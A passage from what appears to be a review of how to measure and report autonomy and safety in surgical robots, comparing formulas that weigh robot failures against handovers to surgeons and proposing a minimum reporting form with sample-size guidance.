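The first switching point, from never handing over to using the position threshold, rises only from 1.2 to 1.4, because the robot would fail most of the trials that this threshold hands over, and even a fallible person does much better on them. The last switching point, to manual work, is far more sensitive to the human failure rate. At a rate of 5%, manual work is best only if one failure is worse than about 24 handovers. At 10%, manual work produces slightly more failures than using both thresholds, as well as 11 more handovers, so it is not the best choice at any value of *R*.

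The mix of cases matters even more. In the earlier example, the robot would fail only 50 of 1,000 manipulations and the detectors would keep the same error rates. If people never failed, the position threshold would be worth using once a failure was as bad as about 5 handovers. Using both thresholds would be worthwhile at about 106 handovers, and fully manual work at about 211. If people failed 5% of the time, adding the rotation threshold would cause about ten more failures than it prevented. A designer who chose both thresholds based on the 40 trials could therefore make an easier series of operations less safe.

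### The most autonomy under a failure cap

A hospital might prefer to avoid pricing handovers and set a limit on failures:

maximise the autonomy rate, subject to failure rate ≤ cap

If the cap is 5% and the person never fails, this rule selects the position threshold, which fails in 2 of 40 trials. A cap is easy to explain and check, and it limits how much safety a designer can trade for convenience.

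The failure rate here also depends on which trials are counted. Franc and colleagues define risk as the expected loss on the cases the program keeps. With the position threshold, the program kept 17 trials and failed two of them, or 12%. A 10% cap on failures among kept trials would therefore rule out this threshold, although its failure rate over all trials is 5%.

Reducing failures below the cap also doesn't improve a robot's ranking. If a second robot had the same autonomy rate and half as many failures, the formula would rank the two equally. A cap set without knowing the human failure rate can rule out any autonomy. If people fail 5% of the trials they take over, only fully manual work meets the 5% cap. If they fail 10%, nothing meets it, and the formula has no solution.

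Under a cap on the failure rate, the policy with the fewest handovers may have to choose between thresholds at random. Suppose the limit is 4%, or 1.6 expected failures in 40 trials. The position threshold alone fails too often, and using both thresholds is safer than necessary. Using the position threshold for a random 60% of trials and both thresholds for the rest meets the limit exactly, with an average of 25.4 handovers instead of the 29 that result from using both thresholds every time. Two patients with identical tissue could then receive different treatment by chance. Franc and colleagues show that randomising is unnecessary if almost no cases fall exactly on the threshold, so an engineer who can adjust the threshold finely can usually avoid it when each case is a separate decision. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), the best capped policy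 may still need to randomise in problems with a sequence of decisions.

The limit can apply to handovers instead. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this when nobody can quantify how bad a handover is but people can handle only a limited number. If a surgeon could take over at most 25 of every 40 trials, the position threshold would again be the best of the five policies.

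Franc and colleagues proved that minimising expected loss, capping the risk and setting a minimum coverage all lead to a threshold rule like Chow's, and differ only in how they set the threshold. A cap therefore implies a weighting of failures against handovers, even if nobody states it. A hospital that chooses the position threshold because of a 5% cap is acting as if one failure is as bad as between 1.2 and 6 handovers. Its surgeons might find that figure shockingly low if they saw it written down.

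### Safety strictly first

Another approach refuses to trade failures against handovers at all. It ranks policies by failure rate and uses the autonomy rate only to break ties:

minimise (failure rate, then handover rate), in that order

Mathematicians call this *lexicographic* ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then their second. Shakerinava and colleagues derive it from a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one, a preference that no finite *R* can represent.

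Strict priority has a practical advantage over a cap. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) points out that strict priority can be applied without knowing in advance how much safety is attainable. If people fail 10% of the trials they take over, a 5% cap is impossible to meet, but strict priority still selects a policy.

Exact ties in failures are rare, so the second goal, autonomy, hardly ever affects the choice. In the 40 trials, it decides only between the position and rotation thresholds, which both had two failures. Otherwise, the choice can depend on a difference in failure rate too small for anyone to measure in a surgeon. If people fail 9.0% of trials, manual work has the fewest expected failures and the robot does no trials, but if they fail 9.2%, using both thresholds is safer and the robot does 11.

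Skalse and colleagues' method softens the rule by allowing a small tolerance. Assuming people never fail, if a policy may have up to one more failure in 40 than the safest policy, the best choice is to use both thresholds. If it may have up to two more, the best choice is the position threshold alone. The tolerance works like a cap measured from the lowest attainable failure rate, and someone again has to choose its size.

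Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice. Surgeons trade small risks against time when they decide that a stitch is good enough. Strict priority makes more sense for a narrow class of failures, such as cutting a major artery, with other failures weighed against handovers.

### Net benefit

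Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they judge a test that sends patients for a biopsy. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy, but a test that sends everyone is useless. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed asking how likely disease must be before a patient would want treatment, and using that *threshold probability*, *p*, to weigh the two errors. Applied to handovers, with *N* as the number of trials, their formula becomes:

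net benefit = needed handovers / *N* − (unnecessary handovers / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A threshold probability *p* of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a missed failure counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary handover. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the calculation to working out a wine importer's profit. Needed handovers correspond to income, unnecessary ones correspond to spending, and *p* sets the exchange rate between them. The table gives the results per 100 trials.

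| Policy | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position threshold | 47.0 | 46.4 | **45.0** |
| Both thresholds | 48.8 | **47.5** | 44.4 |
| Person does every trial | **50.0** | 47.2 | 40.6 |

The best policy changes at *p* = 1/6 and *p* = 1/11, the same points as before, because *p* is 1/*R* when people never fail. If they sometimes fail, *p* becomes *h* + 1/*R*, as in the threshold rule. Net benefit therefore agrees with expected cost on which detector suits a given robot, and its advantage is in how it presents the choice. Plotting net benefit over a range of *p* shows how much the choice depends on preferences, and comparing it with handing over everything and handing over nothing shows whether a detector is worse than having none.

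It also needs a count of unnecessary handovers, which records from real operations cannot supply.

The formula can also score a worse robot above a better one, because a robot that fails more often has more failures for its detector to catch. A robot that never fails needs no handovers, so its highest possible net benefit is zero. The tissue-pulling robot, which would fail more than half of its trials, scores 47.5 per 100 at *p* = 10%.

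Measuring from fully manual work instead of from no handovers removes this defect. In *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a program that can pass cases to people has a value of zero if it passes on everything. In the terms used here:

value = (kept and succeeded − *k* × missed failures) / *N*

If the person never fails, *k* is *R* − 1. If a failure counts as much as ten handovers, the value is +0.025 with both thresholds and −0.075 with the position threshold alone, so using only the position threshold would be worse than not using the robot. A robot that never failed or asked for help would score 1.

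Ranking robots by autonomous success rate alone is equivalent to setting *k* to zero in the same formula, which treats a failure as no worse than a handover. Sayin and colleagues argue that people who judge programs by accuracy are unknowingly setting the penalty for errors to zero. Ranked by autonomous success rate, the best of the five policies is never to hand over, with 47.5% autonomous success and 21 failures.

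### Charging a handover with failures elsewhere

Thompson and colleagues put both kinds of error in the same unit by asking what harm an unnecessary handover does. It distracts a surgeon who might have been helping another patient or watching another robot, and something may go wrong there as a result. If *P* is the probability of such a failure, the robot should minimise:

missed failures + *P* × unnecessary handovers

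The original formula multiplies both terms by the penalty for a failure, so the size of that penalty doesn't affect the choice. Both terms are already measured in failures, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of a surgeon's time equal an injury.

For the 40 trials, the total is 2 + 4*P* with the position threshold, 1 + 9*P* with both thresholds, and 19*P* if a person does everything. The position threshold gives the lowest total when *P* is above 20%, both thresholds when it is between 10% and 20%, and manual work when it is below 10%. Thompson and colleagues did not estimate *P*, but they noted that the right balance depends on the setting.

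A value of 20% seems very high, because it would mean that one in five unnecessary handovers caused a failure somewhere else. When one surgeon supervises one robot and has no other patient, *P* is probably close to zero, and the formula favours doing everything by hand. The formula is better suited to a future in which one surgeon oversees several operations than to the experiment it accompanies.

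The formula also gives no penalty for needed handovers. A surgeon called away for a good reason is just as absent from the other patient, so the argument for *P* applies to every handover. When comparing detectors on one robot, leaving out needed handovers only changes how missed failures are weighted against unnecessary handovers, but it badly distorts comparisons between robots. A robot that could do nothing and always asked for help would score zero, the best possible score, because it would have no missed failures and no unnecessary handovers.

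Nor is there a term for the surgeon's own failures after taking over. Both omissions are easy to repair by charging *P* for every handover and adding the human failure rate:

missed failures + (*h* + *P*) × all handovers

This is the expected-cost formula again, with *R* equal to 1/*P*. If one handover in a hundred caused a failure elsewhere, *R* would be 100.

### Successes per intervention

Engineers who run many robots often want a single score for how much work they get from each hour of human help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed *return on human effort* for fleets in which a few people assist many robots. Leaving out a factor that adjusts for the numbers of people and robots, it is:

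return on human effort = total reward / (1 + total human time)

The added 1 prevents division by zero when no one intervenes. The first STITCH robot's figure of 2.25 stitches between interventions is a simpler score of the same type.

Such a ratio makes sense in a warehouse. In the fleets that Hoque and colleagues simulated, a robot that fell over or dropped its object had to wait for a person to reset it, so a failure lost reward and used up human time. A patient has no reset. Counting successes as the reward and handovers as the human time gives these scores for the 40 trials:

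| Policy | Successes | Handovers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Position threshold | 38 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Both thresholds | 39 | 29 | 1.3 |
| Person does every trial | 40 | 40 | 0.98 |

The policy with 21 failures has the highest score, twelve times that of the runner-up. Running ten times as many trials with the same results would raise its score to 190 and leave the others almost unchanged, because the added 1 matters only when human help is near zero. Hoque and colleagues mention that a safety-critical setting could call for a different objective, such as minimising violations. For surgery, such a ratio is useful only for comparing robots with similar failure rates.

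### Setting the exchange rate

Every method that gives a sensible answer for surgery needs something equivalent to *R*. Vickers and colleagues describe getting such a number by asking a doctor how many biopsies they would do to find one dangerous cancer. A surgeon could similarly say how many handovers are worth accepting to prevent one failure of a particular kind.

The kind matters because failures differ in severity. A separate weight for each type keeps a minor slip from counting as much as an injury:

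cost = handovers + *R*₁ × minor failures + *R*₂ × serious failures

Suppose a minor failure is as bad as two handovers and a serious one is as bad as 50. If both failures under the position threshold were minor, the total would be equivalent to 27 handovers, well below the 40 for fully manual work. If one of them was a serious tear, the total would be 75. The published counts do not separate minor failures from serious ones, because any trial in which the tissue did not reach its target shape counted as a failure.

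The weight of a failure often depends on how reversible it is. On a practice pad, rescuing the robot after a failure takes about as much effort as a handover would have, so *R* is close to 1. In a patient, the weight should reflect both the best available repair and the patient's condition afterward.

#### The surgeon's time

STITCH 2.0 sews much more slowly than a surgeon. If the surgeon has to watch throughout, taking over a stitch therefore saves about a minute and a half of the surgeon's time, less the time needed to switch control. In that case, a surgeon who is at least as reliable as the robot should do all the sewing. Handovers are a drawback in themselves only if the surgeon could do something else useful or rest while the robot sews, or if the interruption itself does harm.

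The burden of a handover also depends on how scarce surgeons' time is. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) studied a hypothetical program that selects patients for intensive care. The program's benefit shrank when only three beds were free, because correct alerts beyond the third could not lead to an admission. Letting very high-risk patients use converted surgical beds recovered some of the benefit, but each false alarm then counted more heavily against the program. A surgeon who supervises several robots has limited capacity, like the three beds, and a colleague on call provides extra capacity, like the converted beds. An estimate of *R* from a quiet operating room would be too high for a busy one, where each handover is a greater burden.

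Weighing failures against handovers can count the same harm twice. If the human failure rate already includes mistakes surgeons make because a handover caught them unprepared, the weight given to a handover should cover only the time, the strain and any effect on other patients.

#### Patients and everyone else

Preferences vary between patients. In Vickers and colleagues' example, a younger man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may wait until the risk is higher. Unlike a biopsy, a handover happens while the patient is asleep, and the patient experiences it, at most, as a longer anaesthetic. Patients on the operating table would probably accept many handovers to avoid one injury. While on the waiting list, the same patients might have chosen a lower *R* if fewer handovers would have let the surgeon reach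 them sooner.

The people who choose the threshold may not bear the full consequences of either handovers or failures. A hospital pays for the surgeon's time, and the patient lives with the injury. If the hospital escapes most of the liability, it has a financial reason to choose a low *R* and let the robot do more of the work. A manufacturer that is liable for injuries but doesn't pay the surgeon has the opposite incentive, and may design a robot that hands over control constantly. The law has not settled which of them would pay. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) lists the surgeon, the hospital, the robot and its engineer as candidates for legal responsibility.

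Patients should at least know about the choice of threshold, because it affects the robot's abilities, its risks and how far a person will be involved. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, argue that patients need accurate information about all three before consenting.

Reasonable people will disagree about *R*, so reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single value. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses a range for a program that refers doubtful cell samples to an expert. Its main range of threshold probabilities, fixed in advance, is 5% to 30%, so a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary referrals at 5% and 2.3 at 30%. In the tissue-pulling trials, the same range corresponds to *R* from 20 down to 3.3, assuming the people who take over never fail. Three different policies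 are each best in some part of that range, so surgeons would have to narrow it before these trials could settle which policy to choose.

### Whether autonomy is worth having for its own sake

Most of these formulas give autonomy no value of its own and reward fewer handovers only because handovers carry a penalty. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) makes the same assumption when it defines a system's competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest cost, given how the human in charge responds. Maximising autonomy under a failure cap instead ranks the more autonomous robot higher even if handovers carry no penalty, so choosing that formula means taking a side in a dispute about what surgical robots are for.

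In 2024, Ken Goldberg and Gary Guthart argued for more automation under the name *augmented dexterity*. As Hari and colleagues describe it, robots perform specific parts of an operation while a surgeon watches closely, ready to take over immediately. The expected gains are more consistent work and less tedium. Suturing quality varies widely between surgeons, particularly when they are tired, and uniform stitches can reduce infection and help tissue heal. Goldberg, a co-author of STITCH 2.0, also links the idea to the shortage of surgeons. Hansen and colleagues cite a prediction that the United States will lack about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030.

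Consistency is a good reason to use a robot because it can improve healing and reduce infections. Studies can measure those outcomes directly, and a robot that sutured evenly with frequent help would deserve the same credit for this as one that did so alone. Less tedium benefits the surgeon, and should be counted when assessing the burden of a handover.

The shortage of surgeons is a stronger argument, though augmented dexterity does little about it, because a surgeon who must be ready to take over at any moment cannot operate on someone else. Access starts to improve when one surgeon can safely supervise several robots, or when someone with less training can supervise one.

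If that became possible, failure rates per operation would leave out much of the benefit. Suppose a surgeon could perform 100 operations a year with two failures, or supervise robots through 200 with ten. The failure rate would be higher with the robots, at 5% rather than 2%. But if the additional 100 patients would otherwise go untreated, and more than 8% of them would suffer comparable harm, using the robots would reduce total harm. Counting untreated patients includes the benefit of wider access without treating autonomy as valuable in itself.

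Battaglia and colleagues question whether autonomous surgery should be the long-term goal. They prefer robots that understand the surgeon's intentions and compensate for the surgeon's limitations, and argue that such collaboration could be more effective than automation alone. In their review of research up to March 2021, they found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patient outcomes.

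That finding is narrower than it seems, because the search was not systematic and concentrated on keyhole surgery. Surgeons had been measuring patients' outcomes after autonomous bone milling for many years. The results of that work still partly support the sceptics. In the randomised ROBODOC trial, the robot completed most of its milling accurately, but its patients had more dislocated hips than the comparison group.

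Khanna and colleagues also put patients' safety and outcomes first. They want designers to apply a "Weizenbaum test", which asks whether a system is useful, so that it isn't adopted simply because the technology exists. They also challenge the access argument, since the places with the fewest surgeons could be the last to benefit from greater autonomy. It needs better sensors and hardware, which would raise the price of machines that poorer countries already cannot afford.

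Someone who values autonomy for its own sake can add a bonus to the expected-cost formula for each trial the robot keeps, which has the same effect as an extra penalty for each handover. Suppose a failure is as bad as ten handovers and people never fail, so that using both thresholds is best. If the bonus doubles the weight of a handover, *R* falls from 10 to 5 and the position threshold becomes the best choice. In 40 trials, the robot would keep six more and fail one more. Outcomes alone would not justify the extra failure, so whoever added the bonus would have to defend it.

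## Reporting standards, and a report that gives both rates

Readers can weigh failures against handovers only if a study reports both. Several guidelines and laws already call for some of the necessary counts, but most were written for other technology, such as software that reads scans.

### Guidelines for research papers

Randomised trials have the clearest rules on denominators. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items on AI to CONSORT, a 25-item checklist for randomised trials that medical journals widely endorse. Under the original 25 items, a trial report should state how many participants each analysis includes, whether they are analysed in the groups they started in, and how precise each result is. A paper on the randomised ROBODOC hip trial would therefore have to state,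 beside its complication rates, that they covered 61 of the 74 patients assigned to the robot.

One of the new items in the extended checklist, CONSORT-AI, is an analysis of the AI's errors, or a reason for not doing one. Investigators decide what counts as an error. Another item covers how the AI's output affected treatment, and its explanation recommends stating any threshold, such as removing a skin lesion when the program's estimated probability of cancer is above 80%. A handover threshold is the same kind of number. But CONSORT-AI has no item on how often a person took over, and its results are reported per participant, so a randomised trial of a suturing robot could follow it fully without giving any rate per stitch.

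Surgical robots usually reach patients in small studies before anyone runs a randomised trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for this stage. It covers errors in the AI's recommendations, malfunctions, users' mistakes, how often people used the AI and how far they agreed with it. Disagreement with the AI is the closest equivalent to a takeover. However, the checklist is for AI that supports human decisions rather than replacing them. Under the first item, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, authors identify their study as an evaluation of a "decision support system". A robot may tear tissue before the surgeon can object, a risk that does not arise when a doctor must accept a recommendation before it has any effect.

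The IDEAL recommendations deal with surgical robots specifically. IDEAL divides the development of a new operation or device into stages, from laboratory work to long-term monitoring. *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) applied these stages to robots and concluded that standardised metrics need further work. For now, developers can choose which rates to publish. *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* (Sarin, Samreen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the advice for early studies, which includes standardising how researchers publish technical and clinical data and documenting changes to the device. Those changes matter because a software update can immediately alter both of a robot's rates. For the same reason, *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024) argues that evaluation will have to be continuous as robots become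 more autonomous.

*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026), a recent adaptation of IDEAL for AI, does include a rate of intervention. Its plan for testing software that outlines brain tumours lists "correction and override rates" and adverse events among the results to measure in the first live trials. It also calls for researchers to set the criteria for continuing or stopping before they tune the model. Measuring both interventions and harms would also suit trials of surgical robots.

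In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) put semi-autonomous robots in the highest of three risk tiers. They propose error logs, standard classes of incident, monthly performance reports and automatic shutdown triggers, but no takeover rate. Their "intervention thresholds" are levels of poor performance at which a product should leave the market, not levels of uncertainty at which a robot calls the surgeon. They leave the minimum size of a clinical trial as "X" procedures. Their examples for the top tier include Versius and MIRA, which Sarin and colleagues class as teleoperated. A takeover rate would be meaningless for these robots, so the tier would need separate reporting rules for robots that can act by themselves.

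CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI don't apply to bench experiments, which provide most of the evidence on autonomous surgery. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, a review of research from 2010 to May 2022, found 129 studies and no clinical investigations on humans. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, is a better model for bench work because a failure detector is in effect a test for an approaching failure. Researchers following STARD cross-tabulate a test's results against the truth, which for a robot produces the table of four outcomes, and report whether they chose the cut-off in advance. Vasey and colleagues list a version for AI, STARD-AI, for use before live clinical trials. Researchers would still have to add what happened after a person took over, since a diagnostic test has no equivalent.

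### Technical standards and laws

The technical standards for surgical robots concern the machine more than the results of operations. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, which describes autonomy through the four functions mentioned earlier, is a technical report that offers only guidance. IEC 80601-2-77 sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. These requirements apply to the machine's design and testing, so a robot could meet them all without its manufacturer publishing a clinical failure rate. Following the standard is formally voluntary, although regulators can accept it as evidence of safety.

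Device laws bind manufacturers, but they mainly address harm. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports enter the MAUDE database without a count of operations. The FDA can ask for more evidence when it reviews a particular robot, but no general rule requires an autonomy rate.

Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a newer US procedure described by Guzman and colleagues, the FDA agrees in advance to specified changes in a device's AI software and to the tests that each change must pass. A manufacturer could use such a plan to raise a robot's handover threshold after clearance. Robots in hospitals would then hand control to the surgeon less often than the robot in the published trial did. A plan that covers the threshold should therefore state how far it may move, and the manufacturer should publish both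 rates again for each new setting.

European law comes closer to requiring a denominator. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk class of devices must write periodic safety reports that include sales volumes and, where practicable, how often people use the device. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which are taking effect in phases. Among these duties, Saini and colleagues list risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, robustness and monitoring after sale. A robot's log could supply nearly every count a reader needs, but the duty to keep one doesn't require manufacturers to publish its totals.

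In the table, "open" means that experts have yet to agree on standard metrics.

| Document | Interventions | Failures | Denominators | Threshold | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | No count | Error analysis, or a reason for having none | Participants | In an explanation | Only where a journal requires it |
| DECIDE-AI | Disagreement with the AI's advice | Errors and malfunctions | Number of uses | No separate item | Only where a journal requires it |
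| IDEAL for robots | Open | Open | Open | Open | No |
| IDEAL adapted for AI | Correction and override rates | Adverse events | Justified for each study | For progress between stages | No |
| SAGES white paper | No count | Error logs and incident classes | Trial size left as "X" | For regulatory action | No |
| IEC/TR 60601-4-1 | No count | No count | None | None | No |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | No count | Machine hazards | None | None | Voluntary, but regulators may rely on it |
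| US device rules | No general rule | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | None for incident reports | Case by case | Yes |
| EU device and AI rules | Logging and human oversight | Serious incidents | Sales, and frequency of use where practicable | Case by case | Yes |

### The share of time under human control

For robots outside surgery, the June 2026 survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* uses the average share of time under human control. With *M* trials, *T*ᵢ time steps in trial *i* and *u*ᵢ of those steps under active intervention, the formula is:

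intervention rate = (1/*M*) × Σ (*u*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ)

The survey also recommends reporting the detector that triggers the interventions and the data used to calibrate it. This is good advice because the rate depends on the detector's threshold, and a threshold calibrated on one task may work poorly on another, as the two-armed tissue-pulling trials showed.

An intervention rate based on time makes slow robots look more autonomous. Suppose a robot takes 100 seconds per stitch, about as long as STITCH 2.0 takes, and the surgeon takes 10. If each sews three stitches of a six-stitch wound, the surgeon is in control for 30 of 330 seconds, an intervention rate of 9%. If engineers speed the robot up to 20 seconds per stitch and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 33%, even though the surgeon still sews half of the stitches.

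Brief interventions also barely affect such a rate, even though a surgeon may need only a second of control to stop a dangerous cut. The time under human control is still worth publishing as a measure of workload, along with the time the surgeon spent watching, but it can't replace a count of units.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars show why intervention counts should be reported with outcomes. California used to require companies that tested these cars to report *disengagements*, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. Companies also recorded their mileage, which gave the counts a denominator. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* covers the year to November 2025 and notes that companies did not have to report disengagements for cars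 operating under deployment permits, which allow more than testing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has now abandoned disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A precautionary takeover counted the same as one that followed a system failure. Suppose two companies test identical cars over the same distance. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 50 times without a collision. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 10 times but have two collisions. Judged by disengagements alone, the second company looks five times better.

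California approved the final version of the new rules on April 28, 2026, as its DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Depending on the permit, companies must also report collisions, immobilised vehicles, miles travelled and traffic violations, according to Inside Global Tech.

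Adding outcomes was an improvement, but surgical reports should count every intervention and give its cause, rather than copy the narrower definition of a takeover. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for that definition partly to avoid reporting routine events, which for surgical robots include the unnecessary handovers that determine whether a detector is worth using. Many needed handovers could also go unreported. A robot that misjudges the position of a fold of tissue may be running exactly as designed, so a manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

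### A minimum report

The counts and definitions that readers need would fit on one page.

| Item | What to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one attempt, the number of attempts, and any exclusions | Rates per stitch and per operation can differ enormously |
| Four outcomes | Kept and succeeded, missed failures, needed handovers, unnecessary handovers | Readers can calculate any rate and apply their own weights |
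| Source of each intervention | Robot, surgeon or safety guard, with routine help listed separately | A robot that asks for help needs less watching than one that does not |
| Safe stops | Number, cause, what the arm was doing, and who finished the work | A harmless stop still leaves work for the surgeon |
| Severity | The harm from each failure and whether anyone repaired it | A loose stitch and a cut artery should not count equally |
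| Human results | Successes and failures after people took control | Handing over helps only if the surgeon does better |
| Threshold | Its value, the data behind it, the software version, and when the team fixed it | A threshold chosen afterwards makes the detector look better |
| Risk-coverage curve | Failure rate on kept units at several thresholds, with the chosen one marked | Readers can see what a different threshold would have done |

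The unit of measurement should be small enough to show where the robot needs help, but the report should also give the autonomy and failure rates for the whole operation, because that is what the patient undergoes. In the STAR pig trials, for example, the autonomy rate was 66% per stitch but zero per join.

In patients, nobody can tell which handovers were needed, so the part of the report that separates needed from unnecessary handovers will usually stay blank. The autonomy rate and failure rate can still be reported, because that split matters only for judging the detector.

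The same gap affects half of the risk-coverage curve. If a clinical team records the uncertainty score for every unit, it can calculate the results at a lower threshold, because the robot would have kept only some of the units it actually kept, whose outcomes are known. A higher threshold would have added units that the surgeon performed, so the robot's outcomes on them are unknown. Patient records can therefore provide the curve only up to the robot's actual coverage, and only if an earlier handover would not have changed later steps.

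It matters when the threshold was set, because a team that has already seen the results can always choose one that misses no failures by placing it just below the lowest score of any failure. A threshold chosen this way would show a miss rate of zero on the 21 trials that the tissue-pulling robot would have failed. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the next failure would still have up to a 1 in 22 chance (4.5%) of being missed. The survey of robot manipulation distinguishes formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results, and a report should state which of these its threshold has.

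### Three published studies on the same form

The table gives the report for three studies described earlier: tissue pulling with the position threshold, wound closure by STITCH 2.0 with up to two corrections per wound, and the live rabbit appendectomies. An empty cell means the results described earlier don't include the value. The counts for STITCH 2.0 are inferred from its published averages and errors. In the rabbit column, the surgeon's keypresses count as routine help.

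| | Thompson and colleagues | Hari and colleagues | Yee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One manipulation | One six-stitch wound | One operation |
| Attempts | 40 | 15 | 4 |
| No intervention, succeeded | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| No intervention, failed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed intervention | 19 | 11 | |
| Unnecessary intervention | 4 | 0 | |
| Source of interventions | Robot (23) | Supervisor (16 to 18 corrections) | Joint guard (1) |
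| Safe stops | | | 1, before the policy affected tissue |
| Severity of failures | | | No failures |
| Success after intervention | 23 of 23 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Uncertainty threshold | −0.310, from 30 earlier trials | None | None |
| Risk-coverage curve | One point: 12% failures at 42.5% coverage | One point: 73% failures at full coverage | |
| Autonomy rate (95% interval) | 42.5% (27% to 59%) | 27% (8% to 55%) | 75% (19% to 99%) |
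| Failure rate (95% interval) | 5% (0.6% to 17%) | 0% (0% to 22%) | 0% (0% to 60%) |

The lower failure rates don't show that the second and third robots are safer than the first. STITCH 2.0's rate is zero only because a supervisor could repair its errors on a practice pad. The rabbit robot's rate is zero after only four operations, so its true failure rate could be more than half.

The most important missing information is how severe each failure was. The tissue-pulling counts do not separate slight misplacements from tears, and nobody knows which of STITCH 2.0's errors would have injured a patient. Experimenters could record severity with little effort by inspecting the material after each failure and saving a photograph.

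### Intervals and sample sizes

The intervals in the table show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the counts. SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, which gives a 95% interval of 63% to 100% for its success rate. The lower end is the rate at which eight successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, since 0.63^8 is about 0.025. The intervals in the table all come from this method.

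Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. If a robot's true failure rate were 1%, it would complete 299 trials without a failure just under 5% of the time (0.99^299). About 300 trials without a failure are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The stricter two-sided convention used in the table requires 368. If one trial fails, the one-sided total rises from 299 to 473. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

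Researchers can use these figures to replace the "X" in the SAGES proposal. Saini and colleagues argue that no single sample size suits a whole stage of development, and that researchers should justify their sample size by the intended use and the precision they need. A team that wants to claim fewer than one serious failure in 100 operations needs about 300 operations, however many animals it used before.

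Counting stitches instead of patients doesn't avoid the problem, because stitches in the same patient tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of stitches per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 20 stitches per patient and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the study needs about 870 stitches, from 44 patients, instead of 300.

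Differences in autonomy rate are usually easier to detect than differences in failure rate. Researchers need about 150 units per robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing autonomy rates of 60% and 75%, but about 590 for failure rates of 2% and 5%. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a new robot works alone more often but far too small to show whether it is less safe. If its authors report only the statistically significant gain in autonomy, readers may assume that safety stayed the same.

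An interval covers only the luck of the draw, not differences between the test cases and the next patient.

### Objections to a standard report

Researchers may reasonably object to another checklist, particularly when they often ignore the existing ones. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* reviewed clinical studies of AI and found that the studies reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI. None reported whether the AI, the equipment or its users made errors. A longer checklist that no one enforces would probably not improve reporting.

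Most of the minimum report requires little extra work, though. The robot's software already processes each request for help and each change of control, so it could save those events with the uncertainty score. Deciding whether each handover was needed is harder, and researchers who cannot do so can leave that cell blank. Journals could make the form a condition of publication, as some do with other checklists, and regulators could ask for it when they review a robot.

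A more serious problem is that a common form could lead readers to rank robots that do different tasks, such as pulling chicken into shape and removing a rabbit's appendix. Standard forms also don't guarantee common methods. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* that organisations assessing the value of these robots use such different methods that they reach contradictory conclusions even within one country.

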